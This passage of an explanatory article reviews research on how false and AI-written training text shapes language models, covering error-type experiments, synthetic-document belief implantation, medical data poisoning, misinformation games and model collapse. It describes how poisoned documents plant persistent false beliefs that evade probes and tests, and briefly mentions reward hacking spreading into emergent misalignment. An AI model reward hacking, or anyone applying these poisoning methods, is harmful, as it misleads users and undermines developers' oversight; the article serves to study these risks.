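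### Training on right and wrong answers to the same problems

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how models handle each type of error. He generated 5,000 mathematical problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct worked solution and once with a false one. He trained small models from scratch on this text, so they had no other source of mathematics.

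In one version, the false solutions contained random errors, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, they followed a false rule for each type of problem, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

Krestnikov then measured how much probability the trained model gave the correct solution compared with every false solution that his error generator could have produced:

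share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(each possible false solution)]

Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a false one, so a model that only reproduced those frequencies would have a share of 50 percent. A higher share means the model favors correct solutions more than their frequency would explain. The table shows percentages averaged over four training runs.

| Parameters | Random errors: share | Random errors: correct solution against the one false solution in the text | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Systematic errors: share |
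|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 65.5 | 71.7 | 43.5 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 45.8 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 80.3 | 89.2 | 46.4 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 77.6 | 87.4 | 48.8 |

The largest of these models favoured true solutions over ones with random errors by nine percentage points, and the smaller models showed no preference. No model favoured true solutions when the errors were systematic. The shares for systematic errors are slightly below 50 percent because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and models tend to give shorter texts more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the shares ranged from 46.7 to 49.3 percent.

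Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure in this kind of research, makes the preference look much bigger. It measures how often a model scores the correct solution above one false solution. Suppose a model has learned that half of all solutions are correct, but can't predict which of ten possible errors the other half will contain. It gives 50 percent to the correct solution and 5 percent to each false one. The correct solution scores higher in every pairwise comparison, even though the false solutions together get the same probability as the correct one. At 86 million parameters, pairwise accuracy was 37.4 points above chance, about four times the excess in the share.

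That splitting of probability matters to users because they usually see only the model's most probable answer. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8 percent right and those trained with systematic errors got 35.5 percent. Some of that gap may come from scattered errors cancelling out, as in the chess models, without any extra preference for the truth.

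Small models put probability on solutions that never appeared in training, so the very low shares in the smallest models don't mean that they favoured falsehoods. In a related test without any false solutions, the 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64.1 out of 100 and the 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7. On a second set of problems, each paired with either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million or more parameters preferred truth to random errors, and this preference reached 59.4 percent at 86 million.

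When a falsehood is systematic, its frequency matters a great deal. The smallest model favoured the false solution in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the solutions in the training text followed the false rules, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Pairwise comparison is fair here because each problem has only one possible false solution. Random errors did much less damage. When the training text contained four different wrong solutions for every correct one, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution a share of 36.1 percent, compared with the 20 percent expected from frequency alone.

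Krestnikov also replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs preferred the original in only 45.9 to 48.7 percent of pairs.

### Errors that look random but follow a pattern

In a further experiment, Krestnikov trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Each false answer to a multiplication problem was the correct product plus one of ten fixed numbers. In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem determined which of the ten was added, so the errors varied from problem to problem but a model could learn to predict them.

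With this learnable pattern, the share for the correct answer was between 43.1 and 44.7 percent at every size, compared with 54.5 to 56.8 percent for random errors and close to 50 percent for one consistent rule. Krestnikov also used patterns that depended on two or three digits. These were harder to learn, and the share rose to between 47.6 and 49.2 percent. When the choice of error depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share was about as high as for random errors. This suggests that variety alone doesn't make false data harmless, since varied errors can still be predictable.

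The correct answer still received more probability than the false answer that the pattern selected. In the 474-million-parameter model, it got 65.1 percent of the probability that the two received together. The result therefore doesn't show that the models had come to believe the false pattern. They may have become less sure of the correct answer without moving towards the false one, and Krestnikov's saved results can't show whether this happened.

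In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov also argued that models favour the truth because it is simpler to describe, and that the preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated. In the main test of this idea, he replaced the single false rule for each type of problem with two, choosing between them at random for each problem. Pairwise accuracy rose from 47 to 79 percent, but the correct answer's share of the probability barely moved, from 47.9 to 47.8 percent. The models had simply split the remaining probability between two false answers. A second experiment, in which one false rule had to store more and more numbers, failed in the same way. He withdrew the claim, along with his claims that models score systematic errors above the truth and that they prefer the truth to random errors at every model size.

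He also reports an exception that he can't explain. One false rule added the same number to the result of the first multiplication in a problem and left every later step correct. The rule is completely consistent, so it should have done as well as the truth, but the correct solution had a share of 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. Evidently, a consistent false rule doesn't always do as well as the truth, and nobody knows yet which features of a false rule decide the outcome.

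This preprint has a single author, its models are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and nearly all of its data is generated mathematics. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. Training on thousands of algebra textbooks gives a large model counterevidence to a false rule, which his models lacked. This is one reason researchers also add false documents to the training of large models.

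### Learning which sources are reliable

A model could also resist systematic errors by giving some sources more weight than others. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) found some evidence that ordinary training can produce this behaviour. The researchers gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two rounds.

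The first round contained questions and answers about these people, along with separate statements of who each made-up name referred to. Every statement carried one of two random strings of letters, which stood for two sources. The reliable source's statements always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the unreliable source's never did. The second round contained only new statements about new names, with the same two strings. After this round, the model answered questions better about the new names that the reliable source had introduced, even though nothing in the round rewarded it for treating the sources differently.

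The effect was small. It first became noticeable at a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It weakened as the model processed more examples between adjustments, and it disappeared when the famous person's name came before the made-up one in a statement. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked directly whom a made-up name referred to, the model did better on statements with a completely new string than on those from the reliable source. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of learned trust, and they have no explanation for it. They tested the effect only on artificial data.

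*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines conflicting texts in the prompt instead of the training data. Models generally favoured sources with a reputation for credibility, even when they could abstain, but the preferences they stated when asked differed from the ones they acted on. The paper also proposes extra training that stops repetition from swaying a model while keeping its preferences between sources. This could help against copied claims in search results, but the paper doesn't show that a model weighs sources in the same way during pretraining.

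A model that trusts a source can also learn that source's errors. When statements marked with the reliable string in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were right 95 percent of the time, the model tended to accept even those that the questions and answers contradicted. The model could judge a source only by whether it agreed with other training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could therefore make a bad source look reliable. The vinegar websites would lose credibility if most other text about shingles contradicted them, but they could gain it if enough other websites repeated their claims.

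## Experiments that add false documents to a model's training

Researchers test whether a large model's wider knowledge protects it from a falsehood by further training an already trained model on documents that all repeat one false claim, then questioning it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents asserting 24 false facts. They wanted to know whether developers could deliberately change what a model takes to be true, which could be useful in safety testing, so they kept adjusting the method until it worked well. They were not studying misinformation as such. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the falsehood as established, totaling about 20 million tokens (words and parts of words). The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B,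 a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, on one fact at a time.

One set of documents gave the temperature for baking cakes as 450°F. The usual temperature is 350°F, which had presumably appeared many times in Llama's earlier training data. The 24 facts fell into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model had already learned |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia dropped its bid to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the model's training text ends earlier |
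| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news reports but no basic knowledge |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

### How far the false facts spread

A model could learn to repeat "450°F" without connecting the number to anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested for what they call belief depth by checking whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it kept asserting the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its activity for true statements.

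For the related tasks, the researchers asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about heat safety in commercial bakeries that didn't mention cake temperatures, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers.

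The trained models consistently used their false facts in practical tasks, except when the facts were egregiously false. The falsehoods also affected reasoning several steps away. For example, false beliefs about gravity changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets. Another model had been trained on the false claim that financial traders unconsciously prefer prices at Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked it to fix a trading algorithm, it built the claim into the program and cited 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi, a name from the false documents. These documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

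Challenging the models had little effect. Slocum and colleagues told them that their latest training contained something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles, but this lowered the rate of false answers only slightly. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the false claim over four turns and pointed out contradictions. The trained models mostly kept to their answers and often argued that Claude was mistaken.

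The researchers also gave a Llama model without the extra training a persuasive prompt asserting each false fact. This model used the fact fairly readily in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged, so the extra training made the model hold on to false facts more firmly than prompting did.

Egregiously false facts were much less stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when researchers asked it to find the errors in a passage. The best predictor of how well the training worked was the probability the original model assigned to the false answer compared with the true one. On most tests, this accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation between facts.

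### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model might say "450°F" while its internal activity still marked the answer as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used probes, simple statistical classifiers that take this activity as input. They trained the probes on true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to the planted falsehoods. Except in the most egregious cases, the probes mostly classified the planted falsehood as true and the original fact as false.

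In a stricter test, they planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained probes to separate the planted falsehoods from true statements. The probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed every fact from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Even a successful probe doesn't prove that the model doubts a fact. The false documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the researchers suspect that the probes partly detected those words.

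Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used a different technique, the Jacobian lens, which translates activity in the middle of a network into words. To look for signs of disbelief, they counted how often words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up while Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, processed a false claim. These words came up often in the original model. Training the model on that claim made them rare, but they still came up for false claims it had not trained on.

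As a side effect, training on a single false fact made models worse at telling the real from the invented. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various names referred to something real or fictional. The list mixed real names, names from well-known fiction, and new inventions such as the Ondari River. The models' scores on three standard tests of ability barely changed. A model needs some such sense of what it has never encountered to abstain on a question about Edda Quill. If the effect carries over to ordinary questions, learning one falsehood could make a model more likely to invent answers about unrelated topics missing from its training data.

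### Longer reasoning and larger models

The strong claim is that greater intelligence would not remove a falsehood such as the wrong cake temperature. Slocum and colleagues tested the effects of more reasoning and more parameters, which usually go with greater capability.

To test whether longer reasoning reduces false answers, the researchers planted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason step by step before answering. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, such as asking it to think for up to 30 steps or to simulate a full working day of thought. They always told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted other known facts. Longer reasoning hardly reduced the number of false answers up to 1,200 tokens, and beyond that the model just repeated itself.

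In one answer about cakes, Qwen described 350°F as common advice and discussed both temperatures before choosing 450°F. It switched positions partway through an answer in at most 10 percent of cases for each kind of fact. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false claim was egregious and away from it if the claim was plausible.

This is weaker support for the strong claim than it first appears. Qwen had learned that 350°F was common advice, and a model that reasoned better might have considered why so many recipes would give the wrong temperature. Also, 1,200 tokens, or under a thousand words, is little reasoning for a hard question. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning deeply held beliefs, and that future training might. They also consider the possibility that the skill helps so little with most tasks that developers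 never train for it.

To test the effect of size, the researchers planted the same number of false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On open questions, models of all sizes gave the false answers at similarly high rates. Larger models also favoured the falsehood at least as much as smaller ones on multiple-choice questions and when asked to choose between a full account of the true situation and a full account of the false one. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the most capable models in the study, which they had to train on conversations instead of documents. The largest model in that series adopted the false facts most strongly.

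The researchers' explanation is that larger models learn more from the same amount of training text, which helps when the text is true but is a weakness when it is false. However, they developed their method on Llama 70B, which turned out to be the most receptive model. Some other model families scored about 20 percent lower on the two harder tests.

Beliefs in egregiously false facts are fragile, which suggests that greater capability could still help. The page on If Anyone Builds It argues that a smarter AI's false beliefs are more fragile. The claim about Roman concrete might be as absurd to a system that knows more chemistry as the inverse cube law was to Llama. The test of model size showed no sign of this, but it covered only six facts and no model close to superintelligence.

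### Consistency, credibility and warnings

Slocum and colleagues found that whether the model believed a planted claim depended much more on whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly than on whether they seemed realistic. It made no clear difference whether the people and institutions in them were real and respected, invented or absent. Technical language had a modest effect on some tests. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' artificial experiment had found a small tendency to favour sources that other training text confirmed, but no comparable tendency protected Llama from the false documents here.

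Models usually accepted a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, though less plausible claims required more. Models trained on reworded copies of a single account gave false answers to direct questions just as often as models trained on varied documents, but they were much less likely to apply the falsehood elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues then added warnings to the documents. One version began each document with a statement that it had been written to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also identified the false claims. The warnings weakened the models' belief in egregiously false claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. The models could understand the warnings, since they readily said such a document was false when asked whether it was trustworthy. During training, they either failed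 to apply this ability or absorbed the claims anyway.

A model did not adopt the false beliefs when Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they tested it without the instruction, it gave the true answers. They suggest that the model had learned to treat the falsehoods as part of a role. The same instruction was much less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

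The documents in this experiment supported the false claim throughout, apart from a warning at the top. A debunking page consists mostly of arguments against the claim, so the experiment doesn't show that a web page debunking the vinegar cure would teach a model to believe in it.

### Small amounts of false text mixed in from the start

The experiments so far favour the falsehood because the false documents make up half of the new training text, agree with one another, and come last in training. In pretraining, the vinegar websites would be mixed in with billions of other pages, including some that contradict them. The Llama results therefore can't show how many false pages it would take to mislead a model during pretraining.

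For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in Nature Medicine, Daniel Alber and colleagues trained models from scratch on text with medical misinformation articles mixed in throughout. The smaller models had 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion tokens, and the larger ones had 4 billion parameters and were trained on 104.7 billion. For the smaller models described in the study's supplement, false articles made up 0.5 or 1 percent of the training text. The researchers then prompted the models with ordinary phrases, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the completions for potential harm.

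*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the number of harmful passages the models produced rose by 4.8 percent even when only 0.001 percent of the training text was misinformation. Scores on standard language tests did not change, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem.

In a training run of 104.7 billion tokens, a share of one in 100,000 is about a million tokens, roughly the length of 2,000 of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiment. Because most of the training text has nothing to do with medicine, false articles could make up a much larger share of the text about a particular treatment.

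These models were small, and they continued text instead of answering questions as a finished chatbot does. Post-training might have suppressed some of the harmful passages. The misinformation was also deliberate, whereas ordinary web errors may be more varied and partly cancel out, like the random errors discussed earlier. But the result shows that false text can affect a model even when it isn't the last text in its training. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

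The team also built a check that compares medical statements in a model's output with a database of 416,302 relationships between medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful responses and that 81.3 percent of its alarms were correct. The check is only partly independent of the models, because software extracted the database from the medical literature, much of which was also in their training text. It helps because it relies on the more carefully reviewed part of that text.

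### Right answers and wrong decisions

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used a guessing game to test whether false training text can damage a model that still answers direct questions correctly. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", using 1,000 statements per country. As a control, they trained copies of these models on the same number of true statements.

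In the game, a simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight city cards. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions from the program, each about whether the capital is among a particular set of four cards. The program then picks the card that best fits the answers, using a code that can correct one wrong answer. Because the program's rule never changes, any change in its choices must come from the model. The table gives percentages, and the column for direct questions shows how often the model scored the false capital higher than the true one.

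| Model | Direct questions: false capital preferred after false training | Game: false capital chosen, true / false training | Game: correct capital chosen, true / false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0 | 6.9 / 21.3 | 56.5 / 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0 | 1.6 / 5.6 | 88.7 / 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2 | 1.8 / 4.9 | 91.4 / 87.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4 | 2.4 / 6.8 | 84.7 / 79.2 |
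| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4 | 1.1 / 2.8 | 95.8 / 88.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6 | 3.1 / 13.4 | 88.1 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 0.3 / 2.7 | 99.4 / 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8 | 2.6 / 6.4 | 84.2 / 78.9 |

Answers to almost every direct question now favoured the false capital, but the program rarely picked it. The error correction explains only part of this. On single questions with opposite answers for the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the answer that fit the false capital 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 percent after truthful training. The two larger Qwen2.5 models were also much less affected in the game than the smallest.

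This result is compatible with Slocum and colleagues' finding that false facts spread into related tasks, although the two seem to conflict. Tian and Rizoiu used short, similar statements that contradicted very basic knowledge. Slocum and colleagues had found that egregiously false facts were fragile, and that repetitive text changed a model's direct answers without the false facts spreading far.

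The opposite discrepancy, in which a model passes the direct test but chooses the false capital in a game, is more worrying. After training on 500 false statements per country, two of the Qwen models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those apparently unharmed facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the smaller model switched from the true capital to the false one, and for 12 of 18 in the larger model. In the smaller model, the preference for the true capital had shrunk from roughly 100 million to one per token to about 1.2 to one, which the direct test still counted as correct.

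Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair one model by training it on the true capitals. It then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 percent of direct comparisons, but in the game it was right only 10.8 percent of the time, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from picking a card at random. Models previously trained only on true statements reached 88.4 percent after the same extra training. The repaired model no longer favored the false capitals, which the program picked on only 25 of 825 boards, but its yes-or-no answers had become almost uninformative.

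That result comes from three runs of one model in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, the repaired model still got 82.7 percent of games right. The repair training made Llama and Gemma models worse at the game even when they had never seen the false statements. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that later correction always undoes the damage, but it does not measure how often correction fails.

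*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up to Slocum and colleagues' work, also distinguishes what a model says from what it does. It adapts their tests to beliefs about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's grading to get a high score. Implanting beliefs through documents did not protect models from emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads from reward hacking to other situations.

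### A false story without its false number

Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from such posts, which made up 1.76 percent of its new training text. They trained other copies on corrected posts or neutral text.

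The researchers then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 after corrected posts and 1 after neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers repeated the original false number, 183. Others said 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false claims.

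The researchers varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which was responsible, and found that the models had learned each error independently. When passages said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, 58.3 percent of answers included false claims of arrests. When passages described charges but gave the number as 183, no answers included false claims of arrests, although 41.7 percent repeated the 183.

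As training went on, the models trained on the false posts almost stopped answering 183 but still gave numbers that were far too high. Neutral training also produced many inflated numbers, so the posts caused only part of that error.

As in the medical experiment, tests of general ability gave little indication that a model had been trained on false statements. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than before, but only 0.31 points lower than one trained on true capitals. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the extra training itself, not from the falsehood of the statements.

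Low-quality text may do broader damage. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025) compared models trained further on junk posts from Twitter/X with models trained on control posts. The junk caused a decline across tests of cognitive ability, and the decline persisted after attempts to reverse it. The experiment tested the effect of the posts' quality, not their truth. A carefully written article can still be false, so filtering out junk would not necessarily remove falsehoods like the cake temperature.

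### Removing and adding relevant documents

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) deliberately created data gaps by removing documents from the training of two versions of OLMo 2, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish its training data in the order the model saw it, along with snapshots of the model taken during pretraining. This let the researchers find facts that the model first learned between two snapshots, return to the earlier snapshot, change the documents that came next and rerun that part of the training.

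The researchers first removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris" (0.5 to 4.7 percent of the documents in each stretch of training data). Accuracy on the affected facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer to that type of question. When they removed every document that mentioned either half (up to 43.7 percent of the documents), the model learned nothing about those facts. Its accuracy on other facts hardly changed in either case.

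The gap between those results suggests that a model can learn a fact without a document that states it. It may combine clues from several documents or build on something it learned earlier in training. This fits the example of the memoir that narrows down Quill's birthday. So deleting the pages that state a fact may not be enough to remove it from the model.

Many exam questions can't be reduced to two names, so for those Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to find relevant documents. They tested questions that the model had learned during the stretch of training being studied. Removing the documents that shared the most distinctive words with the questions lowered the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, and the larger model's accuracy on MMLU questions from 84.8 to 46.8 percent. Removing documents found by a method designed to match by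 meaning lowered accuracy less in every comparison.

Adding documents had the opposite effect. When the researchers moved documents that mentioned both halves of a fact from a later stretch of training to an earlier one, the model learned many of those facts sooner. It still didn't learn all of them, so these documents again explained only part of the result.

Unlike the experiments with planted falsehoods, this one intervened early in pretraining and used ordinary text. However, each intervention covered only a short stretch of training, so earlier documents about the same facts had already influenced the model. The questions were also multiple choice, with no option to abstain. The experiment shows that accuracy falls when relevant documents are missing, but not whether a model free to say "I don't know" would do so or make something up.

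## Training on text written by AI

Unlike the false documents that researchers planted in those experiments, the made-up birthday in Edda Quill's web biography got there without anyone trying to mislead. Once the page is online, a crawler (a program that collects web pages for training) can copy it like any other. Filters that look for spam or bad writing would probably let it through, because it is fluent and tidy. No other page gives Quill's correct birthday, whereas a wrong birthday for Einstein would compete with hundreds of pages giving the right one.

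AI-written text can also displace facts that the earlier text contained. Rare facts disappear first, and a very simple model of training shows why.

### How a rare fact disappears

Suppose a thousand documents describe the history of a district, and one of them gives the date its bridge opened. A model learns exactly how common each document is, then writes a thousand new ones by sampling at random from that distribution. The next model trains only on the new documents, and the process repeats. Because every model learns without error, chance alone determines which documents continue to be reproduced.

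Each draw has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing the opening date. The chance that all thousand draws miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

The date therefore has a 37 percent chance of disappearing in the first round. That chance rises to about 53 percent after two rounds, 73 percent after five and 84 percent after ten. Once the date is gone, no later model can recover it, because each one is trained only on its predecessor's documents. When the date does survive ten rounds, it appears in about six documents on average. A rare claim can therefore become more common by chance, whether it is true or false.

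The number of documents that give a fact matters more than their share of the total. If a thousand documents in a million gave the date, it would have a 50 percent chance of vanishing within roughly 2,900 rounds. If only one document gave it, it would have a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the first round. Facts that appear only once, which the singleton rate counts, are therefore at risk in a collection of any size.

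If the rounds continue long enough, every document will be a copy of the same original, but this would happen extremely slowly with realistic amounts of text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Position* that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) also found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that forgetting is slow in simple distributions when the samples are large.

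A language model can write new documents as well as copy ones it has seen. If a rare fact such as a bridge's opening date is lost from its training data, the model may fill the gap with an invented date, because it has learned that histories of bridges give one.

### The experiment that drew attention to model collapse

The best-known evidence that training on AI-written text damages language models is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, July 2024). The paper uses "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when successive models train on one another's output. In the early stage, models lose the rare parts of the original data. In the late stage, their output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

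The researchers took OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This gave them an artificial data set as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times.

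The results are given as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token of real text, so lower is better. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 on wikitext2 before the extra training and 34 after training on the real text. Models trained only on generated text did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly. But these models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original text may not explain all of the difference.

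In the bridge example, if a hundred of the thousand documents in each round came from the original collection, a lost opening date would have about a 10 percent chance of returning each round.

One prompt in the experiment was a passage about the builders of medieval church towers. The first model continued it with a muddled account of church architecture. The fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. Black-tailed and white-tailed jackrabbits exist, but blue-tailed ones do not. The model had apparently continued the pattern beyond the facts it had learned.

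Later generations produced more of the sentences to which the first model assigned high probability. They also produced some that the first model would almost never have written, which Shumailov and colleagues interpret as errors accumulating across generations. These unlikely sentences are the part of the result most relevant to confident falsehoods, but the researchers measured how probable the sentences were and did not check whether they were true. They also used a small model and didn't pretrain one from scratch, partly because of the environmental impact.

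Their mathematical argument assumes that each generation trains only on the output of the one before. The original article misprinted this condition, and *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) fixed it. The assumption soon became the main target of criticism, because the existing web is still there when a company trains a new model.

### Replacing real text or adding to it

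Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training on generated text. Each model's output either replaced all the earlier data or was added to the original data and all previous models' output. The researchers pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, using a new model for each generation.

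Replacing the original stories with generated text made later models worse at predicting those stories. When generated text was added to the originals instead, later models were equally good or slightly better. Adding text also made the training sets larger, so the researchers trained some models on equally large sets of purely generated text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether a chain of models preserves the text it started with. Such a chain could also preserve invented birthdays.

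Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The first model, trained on T real examples, has an average squared error of

E₁ = σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Here σ² is the size of the random noise in the data and d is the number of quantities the model must estimate. Every later model contributes T synthetic examples. After n rounds,

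error when replacing data = E₁ × n

error when adding data = E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n²)

The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After a hundred rounds, replacing the data multiplies the error by 100, while adding to it multiplies the error by 1.63. Adding data limits the error because the noise from round n affects only 1/n of the accumulated data. Squaring that fraction gives 1/n², and those terms shrink fast enough for the sum to stay small.

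Rare facts can become much rarer even when the average error is small. If the thousand documents about the district stayed in the collection while models added nine batches of a thousand, the bridge's opening date would never disappear. But there is about a 6 percent chance that no batch would repeat it, which would leave the date in only one document in 10,000, down from one in 1,000.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar result when they trained image models on photographs of faces. Adding data slowed the rise in error but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses.

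### Why a small share of AI text can still do harm

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion. They argue that even 1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. For linear regression with plenty of data, their formula is approximately

error = σ²d/n + p²c²

In this formula, n is the total number of training examples, p is the share that is synthetic, and c² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error cannot fall below p²c².

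Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 quantities to estimate. With a million examples, the first term is 0.0001. If 1 percent of the data is synthetic, the second term is also 0.0001, so multiplying the data by a hundred removes only about half of the error. "Collapse" is a misleading word for this case, because the error stops falling at a very low level. If half the data is synthetic, the error stays above 0.25 however much data the developer adds.

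The results of Gerstgrasser et al. and Dohmatob et al. can both be right because they rest on different assumptions about the errors in AI text. In Gerstgrasser et al.'s proof, each round adds fresh random noise, and the synthetic data departs from the truth only because the first model had a limited number of real examples. Dohmatob et al. assume that every synthetic example shares a fixed departure from the truth. This error is systematic, like the vinegar cure for shingles, so more copies don't cancel it out. Gerstgrasser et al. also track the error over many rounds, while Dohmatob et al. track it as the data grows and the synthetic share stays constant.

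Real AI text probably contains both errors that vary between models and errors that models share. For example, different models may invent different birthdays for an obscure engineer. But if they learned a false medical claim from the same websites, adding more of their output to the training data would reinforce it.

Dohmatob and colleagues also studied whether larger models cope better with synthetic data. In their theory, poor synthetic data usually harms larger models more, but models become more robust once they are large enough relative to the amount of data. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 to 204 million parameters entirely on generated children's stories. The larger models did better than the smaller ones with less than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion. In a separate test, mixing generated stories with the originals slowed improvement. The researchers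 expected improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment didn't establish that.

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in the 28 papers they reviewed. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Two of the review's four authors also worked on the Gerstgrasser paper, so the review isn't a neutral verdict on the dispute.

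The review predicts that models trained on a growing mix of real and synthetic data will lose some rare data but will not fail catastrophically. It is unclear how much they will lose, or how quickly. One of the eight definitions is the appearance of hallucinated data, meaning output with no basis in the original data. This definition is the closest to confident falsehoods, but the review makes no separate forecast for it.

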